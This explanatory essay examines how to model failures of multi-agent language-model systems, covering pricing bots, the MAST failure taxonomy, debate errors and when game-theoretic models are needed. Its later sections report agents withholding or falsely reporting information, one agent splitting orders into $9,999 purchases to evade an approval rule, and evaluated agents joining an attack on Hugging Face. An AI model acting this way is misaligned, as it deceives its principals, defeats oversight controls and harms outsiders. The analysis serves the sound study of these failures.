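Writing this as a game would make the prediction worse. If each seller gets a payoff for keeping its price at its chosen multiple of the other's, then each rule is a best response. But the only equilibrium is for both prices to be zero, and the real prices moved away from it faster and faster.

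Manheim lists the bots as an example of catastrophic threshold failure. There must be some price above which nobody would buy the book, but the prices rose for the same reason before and after they passed it. We need the threshold to explain why the sellers lost sales, but not to explain why the prices rose.

We can't infer from the multipliers why the owners chose these rules, but their reasons may have been strategic. Eisen guesses that profnath had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. He thinks bordeebook had no copy and planned to buy one elsewhere if somebody ordered it, relying on its better ratings to attract customers at a higher price. Eisen and his colleagues also started to think about how someone could exploit sellers whose prices were so predictable. If anyone had exploited them, a victim-and-opponent model would have been the right description.

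### Teams that fail at their own task

The best-known record of failures in teams of language-model agents is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces (complete logs of what a team's agents wrote and did) from seven frameworks for building such teams. The tasks covered programming, mathematics and general assistance, and a team failed if it did not achieve its task. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%, but we can't compare the frameworks directly because they faced different tasks. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes these as failure rates "in production", but they come from benchmarks.

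To build the taxonomy, six experts read about 150 traces, averaging over 15,000 lines each, without starting from a list of failures. Three of them then labelled 15 traces independently, in three rounds of five, and revised the definitions whenever they disagreed. In the final rounds their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When people applied the finished definitions to two frameworks that had not been used to develop them, kappa was 0.79.

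OpenAI's o1 language model then labelled the full collection. It matched the experts on 94% of labels, but we would expect about 74% agreement by chance because most failure modes are absent from most traces. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77. The model missed 23% of the failures the experts had marked, and the experts had not marked about 17% of the failures it reported.

The 14 modes fall into three groups. The percentages are shares of all the failures found, and the last column is a judgement about which modes could be strategic, meaning that an agent might choose the behaviour because of what it expects from the others:

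| Group | Modes | Possibly strategic |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%), leaving an assigned role (1.5%), repeating steps (15.7%), losing the conversation's history (2.8%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%) | None |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation (2.2%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), drifting off the task (7.4%), withholding information (0.85%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%) | Not asking, withholding, ignoring |
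| Checking the work | Stopping too early (6.2%), checking too little (8.2%), checking wrongly (9.1%) | Checking too little |

On this generous count, 4 of the 14 modes could be strategic, and they account for about 18% of the failures. Checking too little is included because an agent might leave the work to a teammate. We could test this by seeing whether the same agent checks more carefully when it works alone.

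The true share is probably much lower. In one published example of withheld information, an agent that operated a phone service knew the required username format but didn't tell its supervisor. The supervisor didn't ask, and the logins kept failing. The agent gained nothing by keeping quiet. Cemri and colleagues attribute failures like this to agents not working out what other agents need to know.

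The tested remedies didn't involve incentives either. In ChatDev, a simulated software company, giving the chief executive agent the final say raised the success rate by 9.4%. Adding a check of the finished program against the overall task raised it by 15.6%. Neither remedy changed the underlying model.

This doesn't show that strategic failures are rare in general. Every team in the collection worked for a single principal on a shared task, so its agents had little reason to act strategically. The models were mainly from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generations, which developers have since replaced.

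### From a label to a cause

Finding an error in a failed trace doesn't prove that the error caused the failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in debates, where several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and then answer again. The researchers classified 3,211 failed debates among open-weight models, mostly with the help of small OpenAI models. To check the result, three people each described what had gone wrong in 200 of the debates before they saw the classification. The classification had a specific category for 93.4% of the errors they described.

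The researchers also classified 500 successful debates and found errors in 91.2% of them. Comparing the two sets shows which errors matter:

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Failure to recover from an error | 37% | 94% |
| Keeping a wrong view of the question | 8% | 60% |

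Faulty reasoning was equally common in both sets, so counting errors only in failed debates would have exaggerated its importance. But the difference in recovery is partly a matter of definition, since a debate that ends with a wrong answer has not recovered from its errors.

To model agents that abandon a correct answer to join the majority, we may only need to know how often they make the same mistakes as each other, even though they may look as if they are acting strategically. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each agent is right 70% of the time. An agent that favours A sees two others choose B. If all three make their mistakes independently, B has a 70% chance of being correct, so the agent should switch. But if the other two are copies that always give the same answer, they count as one opinion, and A and B are equally likely. All the agents want the right answer in both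 cases, so a game with separate payoffs would add nothing.

Pitre and colleagues found more recovery failures in teams whose members all used the same model, although these teams had fewer communication problems. Letting agents look up documents lowered the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that require several facts, while increasing the team from three agents to seven had no significant effect. An apparent coordination failure may therefore result from a lack of information.

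Nechepurenko and Shuvalov raise the same concern about comparisons between team designs, which often differ in what the agents can look up as well as in how they interact. They also argue that lists of failures describe what goes wrong but don't predict which design will produce which failure. To test such predictions, they organised copies of one model in five ways, with the same tools and type of prompt, and gave them 100 questions from a prediction market. Three of their five predictions about the forecasts were in the right direction, but no difference between two designs was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

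The labels can also depend on who assigns them and on how much the agents communicate. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that language models can disagree about what caused a failure even when they have the same inputs and definitions. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which applies MAST to agents that can consult a stronger model, notes that several of the failures between agents can occur only if the agents communicate. On coding tasks, agents often ignored the advice when something outside the agent decided when to consult. A team that never asks for advice would score perfectly on this measure because it would have no advice to ignore.

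### When agents have different principals

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, October 2026) covers the conflicts of interest that MAST leaves out. It draws on over 2,500 recorded runs in which each agent had its own principal, files and computer environment. The agents ran on recent models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 488 scenarios, 374 were cooperative, 56 gave the agents partly different interests, and 58 were competitive, such as auctions and contract negotiations.

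Many of the failures still had nothing to do with strategy. Agents could look up who was available, but they mostly contacted others only if the task mentioned that somebody else held a document. No agent in any run went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Lead agents often submitted their work before the others had replied, especially in larger teams.

But when agents have different principals, the same sentence can be a mistake or a lie. An agent on an antitrust case reported that an expert's report was "not provided", although another agent had it and nobody had asked for it. Another agent said it couldn't access the web because its browser was switched off, although it could have fetched pages another way. In the security scenarios, the researchers gave one agent a private memo telling it to cover something up, while another agent held the only evidence. If the first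 agent leaves the facts out of its report, it is following its instructions.

Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that when an agent falsely reports that something was "not provided", an outside observer can't tell whether it is mistaken or deliberately deceptive without logs of the agent's environment. We can describe an honest mistake by identifying the step the agent missed. Deception calls for a game, because the description must include the agent's private instructions and what it expected the other agent to reveal. Logs showing that the agent had opened the file can rule out an honest mistake, but they aren't enough on their own to establish its motive.

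Shekkizhar and colleagues also recommend judging each agent against its own principal's interests. An agent can leak confidential information while producing a correct document, and a single score for the document would not reflect the leak.

### Incompetent and competent failures

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes unreliable agents, which "fail incompetently", from agents that "fail competently" by pursuing their own objectives in ways that harm the whole system. Most of its six failure modes involve incompetence, such as passing on errors or misunderstanding messages. The exception is mixed motives, where agents have partly conflicting objectives.

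Some incompetent failures, not just competent ones, need to be modelled as games. In one of the guide's fictional examples, a retailer's agents learn that old games consoles have become fashionable. The ordering agent buys a huge stock based on demand at the current price, while the pricing agent simultaneously raises the price by 250%. Customers lose interest just as the consoles arrive.

Suppose both agents want the retailer to make as much profit as possible, with these invented payoffs:

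| | Order a few | Order many |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep the price** | 4 | 10 |
| **Raise the price** | 7 | −8 |

The retailer starts in the top left cell. If the ordering agent assumes that the price will stay the same, it should order many, for a profit of 10. If the pricing agent assumes that the order will stay small, it should raise the price, for a profit of 7. When both act on these assumptions, the retailer loses 8. Nothing is wrong with the objective, and each agent's choice would have been right if the other had not changed its action. We need the game to work out what each agent should have expected. A message from either agent could have prevented the loss.

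The guide's example of a competent failure is a dispute between two agents in another retail company. One agent's goal is to keep products always in stock, and the other's is to tie up as little money as possible in unsold goods. The first orders more, the second delays the orders, and the first then marks everything as critical. The second responds by requiring approval for orders above $10,000, so the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999.

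The description we need depends partly on the decision we have to make. A goal-and-metric model can explain why the company loses money, since neither agent's metric is profit. That explanation is enough if the company is going to replace both metrics anyway. But the model can't explain purchases of $9,999, which only make sense as a response to the approval rule. To predict how the agents would get around a new rule, the company needs a game model.

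Distinguishing competence from incompetence is more useful for predicting whether better models will help. A more reliable pricing agent might have asked about the order first, but a more capable stock agent with the same metric might find better ways to avoid approval.

### Harm to someone outside the group

Agents can also do what their group wants and harm someone outside it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that hundreds of the agents had taken part. In a description that covered only the agents, this could be classed as successful cooperation, because Hugging Face was not part of the group.

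We can sometimes add the outsider without using a game. For a break-in, we may only need to record what the agents did, whether they had permission and what harm the victim suffered. We need a game if we want to know why agents joined in, or whether a change in rewards would have made them refuse.

### Why not always use a game?

A game can include everything in the simpler descriptions, but we often can't measure its payoffs. This is the most serious objection to using a game for every failure. We have no table of what each outcome is worth to a language model, and the model's choices can change when we present the same game without its story. Some failures may have no sensible payoffs at all. For example, it isn't clear what an agent would gain by repeating a step it has already finished.

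Exact numbers can also give a false impression of precision. In the console example, the ordering agent should order few if it thinks the probability of a price rise is above 29%. That threshold falls to 18% if the worst outcome is −20 instead of −8, and rises to 40% if it is −2. Reporting only the 29% would hide how much it depends on an invented number.

Games can also be too flexible. If we give a player the same payoff for every outcome, anything it does is a best response. We can therefore always find payoffs that fit a failure after it has happened, so a good fit proves very little. Larger games also quickly become impractical. In Manheim's poker example, adding a third player multiplies the number of possible deals by 903, without counting the possible bets.

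A game doesn't always need exact payoffs, which answers the first two objections. In the console example, the ranking of the four outcomes is enough to find both equilibria and see why the agents miss them. When a conclusion depends on the exact payoffs, we can give the range over which it holds, or test it with many different payoffs, as Cobben and colleagues did.

Leaving the payoffs out doesn't remove the assumptions either. Someone who says that the ordering and pricing agents should have talked to each other assumes that both would tell the truth. That is reasonable because these two agents share an objective. But the two agents on the shared server each had a reason to report a false temperature warning, so messages might not have helped them. We need at least a ranking of the outcomes to tell these cases apart.

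To check that a game does more than fit the facts we used to build it, we can test its predictions about something else. For example, we could tell the ordering agent that the price will rise and see whether it orders less. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* similarly advises organisations to combine several kinds of evidence, such as simulations and records of real use, because no single method is reliable enough.

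These replies justify using games only where expectations matter. For the pricing bots and most of the failures in MAST, we would have to invent the payoffs and would learn nothing that isn't already in the logs.

| Failure | Description needed | Data required |
|---|---|---|
| Two bots price a book at $23.7 million | The two pricing rules | Dated prices from both sellers |
| A team repeats steps or stops too early | A record of the faulty step | Full logs of failed and successful runs |
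| A debate settles on a wrong answer | A statistical model of shared mistakes | Each agent's answers before and after it sees the others' |
| KataGo loses to a weak player | A victim-and-opponent model | Many games against the frozen program |
| Three agents pass a threshold by maximising their own numbers | A goal-and-metric model | Each agent's metric, the total and its effect on the goal |
| One agent orders many consoles while another raises the price | A game with shared payoffs | A ranking of the outcomes, and what each agent knew when it acted |
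| An agent falsely reports that a document was not provided | The missed step if it was a mistake, or a game if it was deliberate | Logs of what the agent had seen, and its private instructions |
| Sellers keep prices high together | A repeated game, with the customers' losses added | Costs, demand, and responses to deliberate price cuts |
| Agents cooperate in a break-in | A record of their actions, with the victim's losses added | The agents' logs and messages, their permissions, and the victim's own records |
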